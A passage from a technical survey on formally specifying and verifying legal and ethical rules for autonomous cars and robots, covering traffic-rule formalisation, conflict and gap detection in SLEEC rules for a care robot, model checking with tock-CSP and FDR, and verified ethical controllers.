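| On red, vehicles must not pass, but may turn right if they do not obstruct others | A car within 2 m that is not turning right stops within three time steps. A car that is turning right, with nobody ahead who has priority, moves within two |

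Article 38 permits a car to go on a green light, but Sun and colleagues' formula requires it to, so they count a car that stays put as breaking the law. They list such cases under inefficiency. A developer would want to know about them, but a lawyer might not call them violations of the article. Deontic logic keeps this difference between permission and obligation explicit.

The 3.5 m distance is also questionable. It is meant to be a safe distance from the stop line, but a car braking at 8 m/s² can stop within 3.5 m only if it is travelling at less than about 27 km/h. If the light turns yellow when a faster car is 3 m from the line, the car can satisfy the formula only by stopping beyond the line. Users can change these values, so a team that works with different roads or interprets the law differently should adjust them and rerun the tests.

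Other findings are hard to dispute. Apollo drove fast in heavy rain or fog, misjudged the distance to a turning bus while overtaking and hit the bus, and hesitated so long at a yellow light that it crossed on red. The researchers repeated each test at least three times to rule out flukes, although they accept that the simulator may have caused some of the problems. Because they gave Apollo the true positions of other road users, the accidents point to its decision-making software, and the tests do not show how many more accidents poor detection would cause.

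### Exceptions and ranked rules

Overtaking rules have many exceptions. In Australia, a driver normally passes on the right but may pass on the left of a car that is signalling a right turn. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022) describes how Bhuiyan encoded Queensland's overtaking rules in defeasible deontic logic and evaluated the model on simulated overtaking scenarios. Priorities among the rules settle exceptions and conflicts, as *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) notes, so a driver who relies on an exception has not broken the rules.

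Sometimes, however, two rules apply and the car cannot obey both. If a van has broken down on a road with a solid centre line, for instance, the car must cross the line, squeeze past or wait. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff mention a method for such cases called rulebooks, which ranks the rules by importance. The planner measures how badly each possible motion would break each rule. It compares the motions on the most important rule and turns to the next rule only if they tie. In this invented example, the car should leave 1.0 m between itself and the van.

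| Plan | Clearance too small by | Time across the solid line | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squeeze past in the lane | 0.4 m | 0 s | 0 min |
| Cross the line | 0 m | 4 s | 0 min |
| Wait for the van to move | 0 m | 0 s | 30 min |

If the rules are ranked clearance first, then the line, then delay, the car waits. If delay ranks above the line, the car crosses the line. It does not squeeze past in either case. A planner that added up weighted penalties could choose to squeeze past if the delay were long enough, but a strict ranking prevents this. A strict ranking also has a drawback, because the smallest improvement on a high-ranking rule outweighs any loss on the rules below it. The measure for clearance should therefore be zero whenever the car leaves at least 1.0 m. Otherwise the planner would always choose a wider gap, even if the car had to drive on the pavement.

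How the rules are ranked can decide the outcome as much as any number in them, and traffic law ranks them only partly. When an obstacle blocks the lane, most drivers would cross a solid line after checking for oncoming traffic. A manufacturer that programs this has chosen to let its cars sometimes break a written rule, so lawyers and regulators should see the ranking before the cars are on the road. The check should also report the crossing as a violation that the ranking allowed. If it reports only a pass, nobody will notice when the car starts crossing solid lines to avoid a ten-second delay.

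Some rules can become impossible to keep, whatever their rank. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) considers the rule that a car must never hit anyone from behind. No controller can satisfy this rule once a collision has become unavoidable through no fault of the car, so the paper rewrites it as a duty not to cause a collision deliberately. The car can still keep that duty, but can do so without braking. A separate rule that measures impact speed would require braking, because hitting the other car at 20 km/h would count as a smaller violation than hitting it at 50 km/h.

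## Finding conflicts and gaps in the rules before using them

A car's planner can rank its rules, so it can still choose which to follow when a broken-down van makes it impossible to obey them all. SLEEC rules have no ranking. If two of them conflict, no robot can obey both, and engineers who check a robot against them will keep finding violations no matter how often they redesign it.

A missing rule is hard to notice because it produces no violations. If the ALMI catalogue had no rule about smoke, a robot that kept fetching ingredients during a fire would pass. A team should therefore check its rules before using them to judge a robot. This requires only the rules and the events and measures they refer to, not a model of the robot.

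### Four kinds of defect

*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) defines four kinds of defect in terms of which traces a rule set allows.

| Defect | Meaning | Example for the care robot |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | In some situation, the robot will break a rule whatever it does next | One rule requires a call for help while another bans it |
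| Redundancy | Removing a rule would not allow any new traces | A rule requires a call within five minutes of a smoke alarm, but another already requires it within two |
| Insufficiency | The rules allow a trace that the team wants to prevent | The user refuses help and then loses consciousness, and the robot never calls |
| Over-restrictiveness | The rules allow no trace in which the robot does something it is meant to do | The robot cannot call promptly for an unconscious user |

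Some conflicts arise every time a rule applies. For example, one rule may require a robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request, while another forbids it to open them for 40 minutes after any request. People usually notice such conflicts when they read the rules. Conflicts that arise only in particular circumstances are much easier to miss.

Redundancy is the least serious defect, but it can cause trouble when the rules change. If the team relaxed the two-minute smoke rule to ten minutes and forgot the five-minute rule, the robot would still have to call within five minutes.

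Closing a gap usually means adding a rule, which can create a conflict or make the set too restrictive. The team therefore has to repeat all the checks after each change.

### A smoke alarm after a refused call

The rules that Calinescu and colleagues give for the ALMI robot contain a conflict. If the user falls and does not agree to a call, rule R3 bans the call for four minutes. If the smoke alarm sounds t minutes after the fall, rule R2 requires a call within the next two minutes. When t ≤ 2, those two minutes lie entirely inside the ban, so the robot cannot obey both rules.

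| Alarm sounds after the fall | Call due by | With a 4-minute ban | With a 1-minute ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 min | 2 min | conflict | call after minute 1 |
| 1 min | 3 min | conflict | call after minute 1 |
| 2 min | 4 min | conflict | call at once |
| 2.5 min | 4.5 min | call after minute 4 | call at once |
| 3 min | 5 min | call after minute 4 | call at once |

Calinescu and colleagues write that the conflict arises if the alarm sounds within three minutes of the fall. But under their rule's four-minute ban, an alarm after two and a half minutes still leaves the robot half a minute to call.

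They suggest shortening the ban to one minute, which removes the conflict for any alarm that follows the fall because t + 2 is always greater than 1.

The revised rules can still conflict if the alarm comes first. Suppose the smoke alarm sounds, the robot has not yet called, and 90 seconds later the user falls and refuses help. The robot must now call within the next 30 seconds, but the refusal bars it from calling for a minute. A robot that calls as soon as the alarm sounds avoids this conflict. Under the original rules, no design could comply if the user refused help and the alarm sounded a minute later.

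The team could also lift the ban when the smoke alarm is already sounding, which would need a new measure. This exception would still need the shorter ban, because a rule uses the values that hold when its trigger occurs. If the alarm starts a minute after the fall, the measure is false when the ban begins, so the exception would not apply.

Calinescu and colleagues also describe a safeguard in the running robot that gives the smoke alarm priority over the ban, which would settle both cases in practice. But the priority is not in the written rules, so software that checks only the rules would still report the conflict.

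### An unconscious user cannot agree to a call

To find out whether rules are too restrictive, the team has to state what the robot is for. LEGOS-SLEEC, the tool that Feng and colleagues built, accepts such statements in a form close to SLEEC. For a fall, the team could write:

```
exists HumanOnFloor and (not humanAssents)
while CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes
```

This describes a trace in which somebody is on the floor, does not agree to a call, and gets help within four minutes. R3 allows no such trace, because its ban covers the same four minutes. If the team had set a ten-minute deadline in the statement instead, the tool would have found nothing wrong, because the robot may call once the ban ends.

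The statement covers people who refuse as well as people who cannot answer, because the original rules have no measure that separates them. Calinescu and colleagues add one, called userResponsive, and combine it with the shorter ban. The main part of R3 stays the same, but its exception becomes:

```
unless ((not humanAssents) and userResponsive)
then not CallEmergencySupport within 1 minute
```

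The robot now has to call for help if the user is unconscious, and wait only if a responsive user refuses. It also needs a new way to check whether the user is responsive, such as asking "Are you okay?" and using trained perception software to detect a response. If the software mistakes a voice on the television for the user's reply, the robot may treat an unconscious person as someone who has refused.

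The repaired rule still has a gap. If the user refuses help and loses consciousness two minutes later, the robot has already read userResponsive, and nothing requires it to call. The team could define an event for loss of consciousness and write another rule:

```
when UserBecomesUnresponsive
then CallEmergencySupport within 2 minutes
```

### Comparing the rules in pairs

Getir Yaman and colleagues check rules for conflicts and redundancies by comparing them two at a time. They use tock-CSP, a mathematical notation for processes in which the event "tock" marks one unit of time, and FDR, a model checker that can analyse tock-CSP.

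1. The software translates each rule into a process that describes every sequence of events the rule allows. One tock stands for one second.
2. It selects the pairs of rules that have an event in common. Of the three ALMI rules, only R2 and R3 share one, CallEmergencySupport, so the software can skip the other two pairs.
3. It runs the two processes in parallel. A shared event can happen only if both processes allow it, and both receive the same values for the measures.
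4. FDR looks for a deadlock, a point at which nothing more can happen. Even time stops, because a process with a deadline allows no further tock until the response has occurred. FDR also looks for a timed deadlock, in which time passes but no other event can ever happen.
5. If the pair has no conflict, FDR tests whether every trace that one rule allows is also allowed by the other. If so, the looser rule is redundant.

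In one of their examples, a firefighting drone must fly home within a minute if its battery is critical and the temperature is below 25°C. Another rule forbids it from flying home for five minutes after it sounds its alarm. FDR returned a trace in which the battery becomes critical at 20°C and the alarm sounds 13 seconds later. After another 47 seconds, the minute is up and the drone must fly home, but the other rule still forbids it. The duty arises before the ban, as it does when the care robot's user falls after the smoke alarm.

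Experts need to know that the translation can block events that a rule mentions but does not currently require. In one example, a rule requires the drone to fly home and a second rule requires it to sound its alarm. In ordinary English the drone could do both, but FDR reports a conflict because each rule's process blocks the event that the other requires.

Comparing pairs cannot reveal a defect that depends on three rules. Feng and colleagues give an example for a robot that opens curtains:

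- On request, open the curtains within 30 minutes, unless the user is underdressed.
- On request, signal that the curtains will open, unless the user is underdressed.
- After the signal, open the curtains within 20 minutes.

The signalling rule and the 20-minute rule together make the 30-minute rule redundant, but neither does so alone. Pairwise checking therefore misses this redundancy. It also cannot show whether the rules leave gaps or are too restrictive, because the team never tells the software what the rules should prevent or preserve.

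FDR needs a finite range for every numerical measure, and a badly chosen range can hide a defect. If the temperature runs only from 0 to 35°C, FDR will never check an exception that applies above 35°C. Inconsistent names can also hide a defect. If a lawyer writes CallEmergencySupport and a carer writes PhoneAmbulance for the same action, the software treats them as different events and may not check the two rules against each other.

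### How the pairwise method performed

Experts in ethics, law, psychology and engineering tried the method on two robots. Among 17 rules for the firefighting drone, it found eight conflicting pairs and 22 redundant ones. Among 21 rules for a robot that helps people get dressed, it found three conflicting pairs and six redundant ones. The experts confirmed all of these.

Many of the problems came from experts writing similar rules independently. The conflicts in the dressing robot's rules arose mainly because different people wrote the same rule using different names for the robot's capabilities. The experts solved most of the problems by deleting, merging or rewording rules, which left nine rules for the drone and 16 for the dressing robot.

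Only 49 of the 210 possible pairs among the dressing robot's rules needed checking. With the original deadlines, checking each rule set took at most 2,300 seconds (about 38 minutes) on a large server. With deadlines four times as long, the slowest set took more than five hours. With deadlines eight times as long, the redundancy check on the largest set did not finish within six hours. The measures can change at every tock, so each extra second multiplies the number of situations FDR has to examine.

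In *Specification and Validation of Normative Rules for Autonomous Agents*, Getir Yaman, Burholt and colleagues (2023) used a laptop to check a set of nine rules in under 30 seconds and a set of seven in under 70 seconds. They expected 100 to 200 rules to take no more than tens of minutes, which now looks optimistic.

Using a longer tock can save time. The original R2 and R3 have limits of two and four minutes, so a tock could stand for two minutes, and the four-minute ban would then take two tocks instead of 240. The 2025 version of the tool did not yet do this.

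### Searching the whole rule set

LEGOS-SLEEC analyses all the rules together. It first replaces exceptions with ordinary conditions. The original R3 becomes two rules, one requiring a call if the user agrees and one banning it if she does not.

The tool then translates the rules into first-order logic, which can express "for every" (∀) and "there is" (∃). If a is the time of a smoke alarm and c the time of a call, R2 becomes:

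∀a ∃c (a ≤ c ≤ a + 2)

This means every smoke alarm is followed by a call within two minutes. These formulas represent times as numbers, so the software does not have to count through every second.

The team also supplies a list of concerns, which are things the rules should prevent, and a list of functions that the rules must leave possible. A solver called LEGOS then searches for particular kinds of trace.

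| Defect | What the solver looks for | Result that reveals the defect |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict whenever a rule applies | A trace that triggers the rule and obeys the whole set | No such trace |
| Conflict in some situations | A trace that has broken no rule so far, but triggers a rule whose response another rule already blocks | A trace |
| Redundancy | A trace that breaks this rule but obeys all the others | No such trace |
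| Insufficiency | A trace that obeys every rule but contains the concern | A trace |
| Over-restrictiveness | A trace that obeys every rule and performs the function | No such trace |

If the solver finds a trace, the team can read it as a short account of what goes wrong. If no trace exists, the solver produces a proof, and the tool highlights the words in the rules that the proof depends on. For the conflict between the smoke and fall rules, the tool would show a situation where they clash and highlight the relevant parts of both.

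The search can miss a conflict that becomes unavoidable before any rule blocks the response. Suppose the robot must call between two and three minutes after the user falls. When the doorbell rings, it must ask the visitor for help within two minutes, and after asking it may not call for five minutes. If the user falls just as the doorbell rings, the robot cannot obey all of these rules. The tool does not report a conflict at that moment because nothing has blocked the call yet. It should report one later, when the robot asks the visitor for help, which may be enough to alert the team.

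The search for gaps covers only the concerns that somebody has listed. The solver also uses only the facts it is given. If the team adds userResponsive but never states that an unconscious person cannot agree to a call, the solver may produce a trace in which an unconscious person agrees to one, and wrongly report that the robot can help that person.

### What the tool found in nine rule sets

Feng and colleagues tested LEGOS-SLEEC on 233 rules for nine systems, including the ALMI robot, the dressing robot, an industrial robot arm, a forest-protection system and several driving and healthcare systems. Each system had between 15 and 39 rules, with ALMI at the top of that range. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers wrote the rules and reviewed them by hand before running the tool. They then judged whether each reported issue was real.

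| Defect | Judged real | Judged spurious |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict whenever a rule applies | 0 | 0 |
| Conflict in some situations | 20 | 0 |
| Redundancy | 8 | 0 |
| Over-restrictiveness | 2 | 0 |
| Insufficiency | 38 | 6 |

These figures add up to 68 real issues, although the total in the paper's abstract is 62. More than half were gaps, and every system had at least one. The ALMI rules had three conflicts and one real gap.

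The 20 conflicts show why reading the rules is not enough. Each involved two or three rules and arose only when two or three measures, out of 20 to 33, had particular values. The earlier review had probably removed the more obvious conflicts.

The gaps needed the most discussion. In a system that monitors patients' health, for example, the experts had to decide whether letting patients disconnect their sensors was a problem. All six spurious reports came from concerns that the experts had stated too generally.

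The analysis took about 20 to 50 seconds per system on an ordinary laptop. The experts spent around 140 hours developing, collecting and evaluating the nine case studies. They said they would rather have used the tool from the start, and that skipping the manual review would have saved them at least ten hours. When they repaired the rules, 60% of their changes added a rule and 23% refined one. They rarely deleted or merged rules.

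Co-authors of the paper judged the issues, although they had not developed the tool. The study also did not measure how many defects the tool missed, since nobody had a complete list of them. It therefore gives good evidence that most reported issues are worth investigating, but much weaker evidence that a rule set with no reported issues is sound.

### Language models as explainers and repairers

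Users of both methods wanted more help with the results. The eight people who tried the 2023 pairwise tool, including lawyers and philosophers, found its language easy to use but wanted clearer messages than FDR's raw output. The experts who used LEGOS-SLEEC asked for suggested repairs.

Language models could help with both. In 2024, Feng, Marsso and colleagues addressed the lack of common sense by having a language model suggest relationships between capabilities, such as that an unconscious person cannot agree to anything. Calinescu and colleagues list SLEEC-LLM, a 2025 tool that puts counterexamples into ordinary language, as an aid to debugging and resolving defects. They give no figures on how often its explanations are correct or lead to a good repair.

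A wrong relationship could be worse than a poor explanation, because it changes which situations the solver checks. If a language model suggested that a person on the floor is always unconscious, the solver would exclude every case in which someone falls and refuses help, and could miss the conflict with the smoke alarm. Someone who knows the setting should therefore approve each relationship before the solver uses it.

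A suggested repair can also resolve a conflict by removing the protection that caused it. If a language model deleted the ban from R3, the smoke and fall rules would no longer conflict, but the robot could call for help against the user's wishes. The team can guard against this by listing "a responsive user refuses and the robot calls within a minute" as a concern. LEGOS-SLEEC would then report a gap as soon as a person or language model deleted the ban.

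## Modelling the robot's behaviour and checking it against the rules

Once a team has repaired its rules, it needs a model of the robot's behaviour to check against them. The kind of model determines which faults the check can find. In the hypothetical ALMI design described earlier, for example, the robot finished its current task before it responded to a fall. A model without a clock would show that the call for help has to wait, but not that it comes a minute too late.

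### Five kinds of behaviour model

| Model | What it captures | What it leaves out | What reads it | Where it usually comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow or Petri net | The order of tasks, and tasks that compete for the same arm or tool | Durations, unless engineers add them, and what happens inside each task | A general model checker such as NuSMV, after translation | Engineers draw it, and the robot may run it directly |
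| RoboChart state machine | Reactions to events, deadlines, and several machines running in parallel | The physics of movement and the quality of the sensors | FDR, after automatic translation into tock-CSP | Engineers draw it before they write the code |
| Behaviour tree | Which task has priority, and what the robot tries when a task fails | What happens inside each task, including how long it takes to stop | A general model checker, after translation | It is normally part of the robot's program |
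| Belief-desire-intention program | Why the robot chooses one action over another | Whether its beliefs are true, and the control of its motors | AJPF, a checker for agent programs | It is the program itself, or software extracts it from the program |
| Markov decision process | Choices whose results have known probabilities | The evidence behind the probabilities | PRISM, a probabilistic model checker | Engineers build it from data or estimates, or export it from another model |

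In a Petri net, a token could stand for the care robot's arm. The task of fetching ingredients takes the token and returns it at the end, so any emergency action that needs the arm has to wait. An ordinary Petri net shows this dependence but not how long the wait lasts.

A behaviour tree arranges tasks in branches, and the robot's software runs through them in a fixed order many times a second. If the emergency branch comes before the cooking branch, a fall can interrupt the cooking on the next pass. The tree does not show that the robot may need three minutes to put down what it is carrying.

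Belief-desire-intention programs represent a robot's decisions in terms similar to those people use to describe their own. Beliefs are the robot's information about the world, which may be wrong. Desires are its long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing. The program repeatedly takes in new information, selects a rule that fits its beliefs and goals, and acts. An assessor can therefore trace a choice back to the beliefs that led to it.

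In a Markov decision process, the robot chooses an action in each state, and the action leads to other states with specified probabilities. If an emergency call connects 95% of the time and the robot may try twice, the chance of getting through is 1 − 0.05², or 99.75%. This assumes that the two attempts fail independently. If the usual cause of failure is a dead line, the second attempt usually fails too, and the true chance is close to 95%.

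Engineers can draw a model first and write or generate the code from it, or they can extract a model from existing code. A model drawn first is usually smaller and easier to check, but it goes out of date if a programmer changes the code without updating the diagram. Extraction starts from the real program, but it requires knowing exactly what the program means.

The Care-O-bot, a domestic robot assistant, shows how hard the second route can be. The University of Hertfordshire kept the robot's control rules in a database. Each behaviour had preconditions, a list of actions, a priority, and a setting for whether other behaviours could interrupt it. Researchers had translated an early set of rules by hand for the model checkers NuSMV and Spin, but those in the database then changed. Gainer's undergraduate dissertation, *Verification for a Robotic Assistant*, therefore developed a tool that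 translates the rules into NuSMV's input automatically and asks the user about ambiguous ones.

The database had no fixed syntax and the behaviours had no formal specification, so Gainer worked out their meaning by analysing the rules and writing to the Hertfordshire team. If he misunderstood how one behaviour interrupts another, every model the tool produced would contain the same mistake, and NuSMV could not detect it.

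### Turning the robot and the rule into processes

RoboChart suits the care robot because the robot's rules concern events and deadlines. Getir Yaman and colleagues check a RoboChart model against one rule at a time.

1. Engineers declare the robot's events and measures and draw its states. A transition between states can have a triggering event, a condition and an action, and the diagram can set durations and deadlines.
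2. RoboChart's software translates the diagram into a tock-CSP process.
3. The SLEEC tool translates the rule into another tock-CSP process.
4. FDR searches for a trace that the robot's process can produce and the rule's process does not allow.
5. If FDR finds such a trace, it returns it as a counterexample. If it finishes the search without finding one, the model passes.

Under their translation, the original fall rule R3 becomes the following process, with one tock for each minute:

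```
R3 = Trigger ; Monitoring ; R3

Trigger = HumanOnFloor → Skip
          □ CallEmergencySupport → Trigger

Monitoring = 0 ◀ (humanAssents?a →
                if a then 4 ◀ (CallEmergencySupport → Skip)
                else Wait(4))
```

The process Trigger waits for a fall. The symbol □ marks a choice, so the robot may also call for help for another reason. Trigger then keeps waiting for a fall. Skip ends a process, and the semicolon starts the next one.

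After a fall, Monitoring reads the user's answer and stores it as a. The "0 ◀" means this must happen before any time passes. If she agrees, "4 ◀" allows at most four tocks before the call. If she does not, Wait(4) lets four tocks pass without allowing a call. R3 then starts again.

Both processes now describe sets of traces, so the software can compare them. In ordinary trace refinement, the robot passes if every trace it can produce is also a trace of the rule.

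### Why ordinary refinement fails when rules read measures

Almost any robot would fail an ordinary refinement check if it were applied literally. For example, the care robot fetches ingredients, but R3 has no event for this, so a trace containing FetchingIngredients is not a trace of R3. We can easily fix this by ignoring events that do not appear in the rule.

Measures are more difficult, because tock-CSP represents each reading as an event too. The process for the revised fall rule reads two measures in a fixed order, humanAssents and then userResponsive. A sensible robot would find out whether the user can respond before asking whether she agrees to a call. If the software treats readings like other events, this robot fails the check because it takes the readings in the opposite order.

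Ignoring the readings is worse, because no timing of the call would then count as a violation. The software could match a call made after the user refused with a trace of the rule in which she had agreed. It could also pass a robot that never called after she agreed, by matching its behaviour with a trace in which she had refused.

| What the robot does after a fall | Readings treated as ordinary events | Readings ignored | York method |
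|---|---|---|---|
| It checks that the user is responsive, asks for her agreement, gets it and calls within the limit | **wrongly fails** | passes | passes |
| A responsive user refuses, and it calls at once | fails | **wrongly passes** | fails |

Calinescu and colleagues explain that standard notions of conformance do not separate what a robot does to carry out its task from what it does to perceive its surroundings. A rule that depends on temperature does not require the robot to have a thermometer, since the robot could get the temperature from another system.

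The York group's definition therefore treats events and readings differently. A model conforms to a rule if, for each trace of the model, the rule has a trace that meets two conditions:

- Both traces contain the same events from the rule, in the same order and with the same timing.
- At each of these events, the two traces have recorded the same values for the rule's measures.

The robot may do other things, read other measures, and read the rule's measures in any order. The definition also adds a process called Stop, which does nothing, to the end of the model. Rule processes run forever, so without Stop a robot would fail the check just for finishing its work.

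### The late emergency call, event by event

The table sets the counterexample for the flawed ALMI design against what R3 requires at each point.

| Trace | Minutes since the fall | What happens | What R3 requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| MealTime | | A meal is due | Nothing |
| userOccupied.false, InformUser | | The user is free, and the robot tells her | Nothing |
| tock | | A minute passes | Nothing |
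| FetchingIngredients | | The robot starts to fetch ingredients | Nothing |
| HumanOnFloor | 0 | The user falls | A call within four minutes if she agrees |
| tock, tock, tock | 3 | The robot is still busy with the ingredients | A call within one more minute if she agrees |
| AbandonFetchingIngredients | 3 | The robot gives up the task | The same |
| tock | 4 | The robot has no answer from her yet | A call now if she agrees |
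| tock | **5** | Another minute passes | The deadline has passed if she agrees |
| humanAssents.true | **5** | She agrees | **The deadline applied, so the robot has broken the rule** |
| CallEmergencySupport | **5** | The robot calls | The call is one minute late |

To compare this trace with R3, the software keeps the fall, the five tocks, the call and the user's answer. When she agrees, no trace of R3 has more than four tocks between the fall and the call, so the model fails. If she had refused, a call after five minutes would have been legal, because the ban would have ended after four.

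The trace also helps the engineers choose a repair. If the robot could abandon its task in two minutes instead of three, the call would come after four minutes, which just meets the limit. If it asked the user while putting the ingredients down, it could call after three minutes. After either change, the engineers have to run the check again.

### The firefighting drone and the dressing robot

Getir Yaman and colleagues tried the method on the firefighting drone and the dressing robot, using the rules that the experts had already revised.

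| | Firefighting drone | Dressing robot |
|---|---|---|
| Rules after revision | 9 | 16 |
| Rules checked against the model | 2 | 5 |
| Model | One state machine | Several state machines in parallel |
| Checking time | 14 seconds for two rules | 863 seconds for four of the rules |
| Rules violated | 1 | 1 |

The team checked only rules whose events all appeared in the model, because the experts had also written rules for capabilities they imagined the robots might have in future. Seven of the drone's rules were therefore never compared with its design, so it would be wrong to report the result as "one violation in nine rules". The team gives checking times but no state counts, and it used a server with 2 terabytes of memory, so it is hard to predict from these times how a larger model would perform on a laptop.

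An early check found that the drone could fly home one second after sounding its alarm, although a rule forbade this within five minutes of the alarm. In the counterexample, the drone's battery was almost empty. The revised rule applies only when the battery is charged, and the drone passes it with no change to its design. The revision is reasonable, since a drone that waits five minutes on an almost empty battery may crash.

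The violation in the final evaluation concerned another battery rule. When the battery is critical, the drone must sound its alarm if somebody is nearby and the temperature is above a set limit; otherwise, it must fly home. The drone checked for people while recording but not again when it left, so it could fly home when the rule required the alarm. Correcting this requires changing the design.

The dressing robot's violation is harder to judge. If the user abandons dressing, a rule gives the robot two minutes to agree with her on another attempt. If that fails, the robot must call support if she agrees to it. In the counterexample, the user has fallen and agreed to a call, and the robot has started to place it. Another part of the program then signals that dressing has been abandoned. The design requires the call to go through within one minute, but the dressing rule blocks it for two minutes.

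The translation of the dressing rule blocks a call for a user who has fallen, although the rule's ordinary wording does not forbid one. The drone conflict described earlier also came from translation. A domain expert decided that the one-minute deadline was too strict and the design should relax it. But the fall rule, as printed in the paper, also sets a limit of one minute, so the relaxed design could break that rule. It would be safer to rewrite the dressing rule so that it no longer blocks calls made for another reason.

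### Earlier ethical and safety controllers

Researchers had already verified robots that choose between actions on ethical grounds. One approach uses a consequence engine, which simulates each available action and filters out those with worse outcomes for people. In the original experiments, a small wheeled robot tried to stop other robots, which stood in for people, from moving into a hole. It succeeded every time when one "person" was at risk. With two at risk, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%.

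In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015), Dennis, Fisher and Winfield rebuilt the engine in a form that AJPF could check. A model checker cannot search the infinite number of positions in a real room, so they used a five-by-five grid with the hole in the centre. At each step, the robot could move to any square, and each person had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

AJPF proved that the robot always reached its goal. It could not prove that nobody fell into the hole, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and a person. It did prove a weaker property, that if the robot believes a person is in danger and believes it has a safe path to her, she never falls in.

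Dennis and colleagues also exported the model to PRISM, which calculates probabilities. The first person never fell in, and the second fell in with a probability of 0.71875. The simulated robot therefore saved at least one person every time and both about 28% of the time, compared with 58% and 9% for the physical robots. They attribute the difference mainly to the crude grid, in which the robot could reach any square in one step. The people also moved differently in the simulation. The calculated probability is exact for the grid, but it is not a reliable prediction of what a physical robot will do.

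A separate check left out the grid. The engine chose among four abstract actions, each of which could have any combination of four outcomes: a person in the hole, the robot in the hole, a person in a collision, or the robot in a collision. That gives 16 combinations for each action and 65,536 for all four. AJPF explored them all and proved that the engine selected an action that put a person in the hole only if every other action did so too. This is strong evidence that the engine ranks outcomes as intended, provided it predicts them correctly.

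But the verified program was a new version in Java, while the physical robots had run a Python program that scored actions differently. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues brought the check closer to the code that controls the robot by writing the ethical decisions as a belief-desire-intention program in Python, which software translated automatically for AJPF. For the translation to work, they had to restrict how programmers write the rules. For example, a rule's actions may not contain loops.

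The experiments used Asimov's laws of robotics because they are simple and well known, without claiming that they were suitable for real robots. One NAO humanoid played a person and another had the ethical controller. The robot with the controller walked into danger when the "person" ordered it to, but ignored an order when it had to keep the "person" away from danger.

AJPF then checked the order of the laws for every combination of inputs it was given. Bremner and colleagues argue that nobody can show that a robot always does the right thing in an unpredictable world, but a check can show that it acts for the right reasons. In the physical trials, the robot's simulation predicted travel times inaccurately, so the robot sometimes reached the "person" from the side instead of meeting it head-on. The model checker took the simulation's results as given.

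Checking industrial robots also requires a model of the worker. SAFER-HRC, which Askarpour and colleagues at the Politecnico di Milano presented in 2016, starts with a general model of the operator, the robot and the workplace. Engineers adapt this model to their application and describe it in TRIO, a temporal logic. A checker called Zot then searches the model for hazards known from safety standards. Zot searches histories only up to a chosen length, and with a limit of 20 steps it will miss a hazard that first appears at step 30, so an assessor should ask how the engineers chose the limit.

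### When the search never finishes

Bremner and colleagues' check took under a minute when the robot had to choose between two tasks, but several days when it had to choose among three.

| | Two tasks | Three tasks, any comparisons | Three tasks, consistent comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| States in the model | 1,192 | unknown | 1,708,076 |
| Time for each law | 43 to 52 seconds | stopped after a week | 64 to 76 hours |

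The number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of tasks because the robot compares tasks in pairs. Two tasks make one pair, and three tasks make three. The robot makes five comparisons for each pair. Three of them have three possible results (one task is better, the other is better, or neither is), and the other two have two. That allows up to 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 108 combinations of results for one pair and up to 108³, or about 1.26 million, for three pairs.

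This growth is called state explosion. It can make a check run for days or use up the computer's memory without producing a result. An unfinished check does not count as a pass, even if it has found no violation, because a situation it has not yet tried may contain one.

Widely different timescales can cause the same problem. Calinescu and colleagues point out that a user's consent may need renewing only after days or weeks, while a robot processes sensor data in fractions of a second. A model that covered two weeks in steps of a tenth of a second would need about 12 million steps. The team can avoid this by using two models, one for renewing consent and one for the minutes after a fall.

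A longer time unit also reduces the number of states but makes the verdict less exact. If a tock stands for a minute, a delay of 4 minutes 50 seconds may contain only four tocks, depending on when the fall happens between two of them. The call would then pass R3 although it is late. Engineers can use shorter tocks or check against a stricter limit. If they allow at most three tocks between the fall and the call, the real delay is always under four minutes.

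Other remedies keep the full time scale. Engineers can check each rule separately, on several computers at once if necessary, or remove parts of the model that cannot affect the rule. Gainer's tool lets the user choose how much timing detail to keep. Getir Yaman and colleagues also see promise in theorem proving, which can establish a property mathematically without visiting every state. They note that FDR supports timed models but was not optimised for them.

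### Rules that pass without being tested

If the engineers forget to connect the fall detector in the diagram, HumanOnFloor never occurs, so the model passes the fall rule, R3, however slowly the robot would have called after a fall. Engineers call this a vacuous pass. It is more dangerous than an unfinished search because the report looks the same as one for a real pass.

A mismatch in names can have the same effect. Bremner and colleagues print three properties for Asimov's laws, each beginning with the condition that the robot believes a task is its "current_plan", but their printed program stores the chosen task as "current_task". This is probably a misprint, but if the files they gave the checker had the same mismatch, the condition would never hold and all three laws would pass untested.

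The condition can also be false in exactly the cases that matter. Dennis and colleagues proved for both people on the grid that the robot saves anyone in danger whom it can safely reach. This was surprising because the robot cannot save two people at once. But whenever both were in danger, the hole lay between the robot and the second person, so the property did not require the robot to save her. The robot was in that position because it had first moved to the far corner, the closest square to its goal that it could safely reach.

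Exceptions can also remove the duty a rule was meant to impose. The dressing robot must call support within a minute of a fall, "unless not assentToSupportCalls unless emergency". The experts meant it to call in an emergency even without the user's assent. But an exception that specifies no response cancels the duty, so the rule as written requires no call in an emergency. The model passed this rule, as would a robot that did nothing in an emergency.

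The remedy is to use the checker to try to prove something that should be false. For R3, the engineers try to prove that HumanOnFloor never occurs. The attempt should fail and return a trace that includes a fall. If the proof succeeds, the pass on R3 was vacuous. They should do the same for each exception, for example by checking for a trace in which the user falls and refuses help. They can also plant a fault, such as delaying the call to six minutes. If the model still passes, something is wrong with the check.

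A model can also pass because it gets stuck. Suppose the engineers' diagram gives the call a four-minute deadline, but fetching blocks the call for five minutes. After four minutes, the model can neither make the call nor let time advance. Its traces end there, so none of them contains a late call. Engineers can find this problem by checking the robot's model for deadlock before they compare it with any rule.

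### An environment that is too kind

Every check includes assumptions about people and equipment outside the robot's program. If the ALMI engineers had assumed that falls happen only while the robot is idle, their flawed design would have passed R3.

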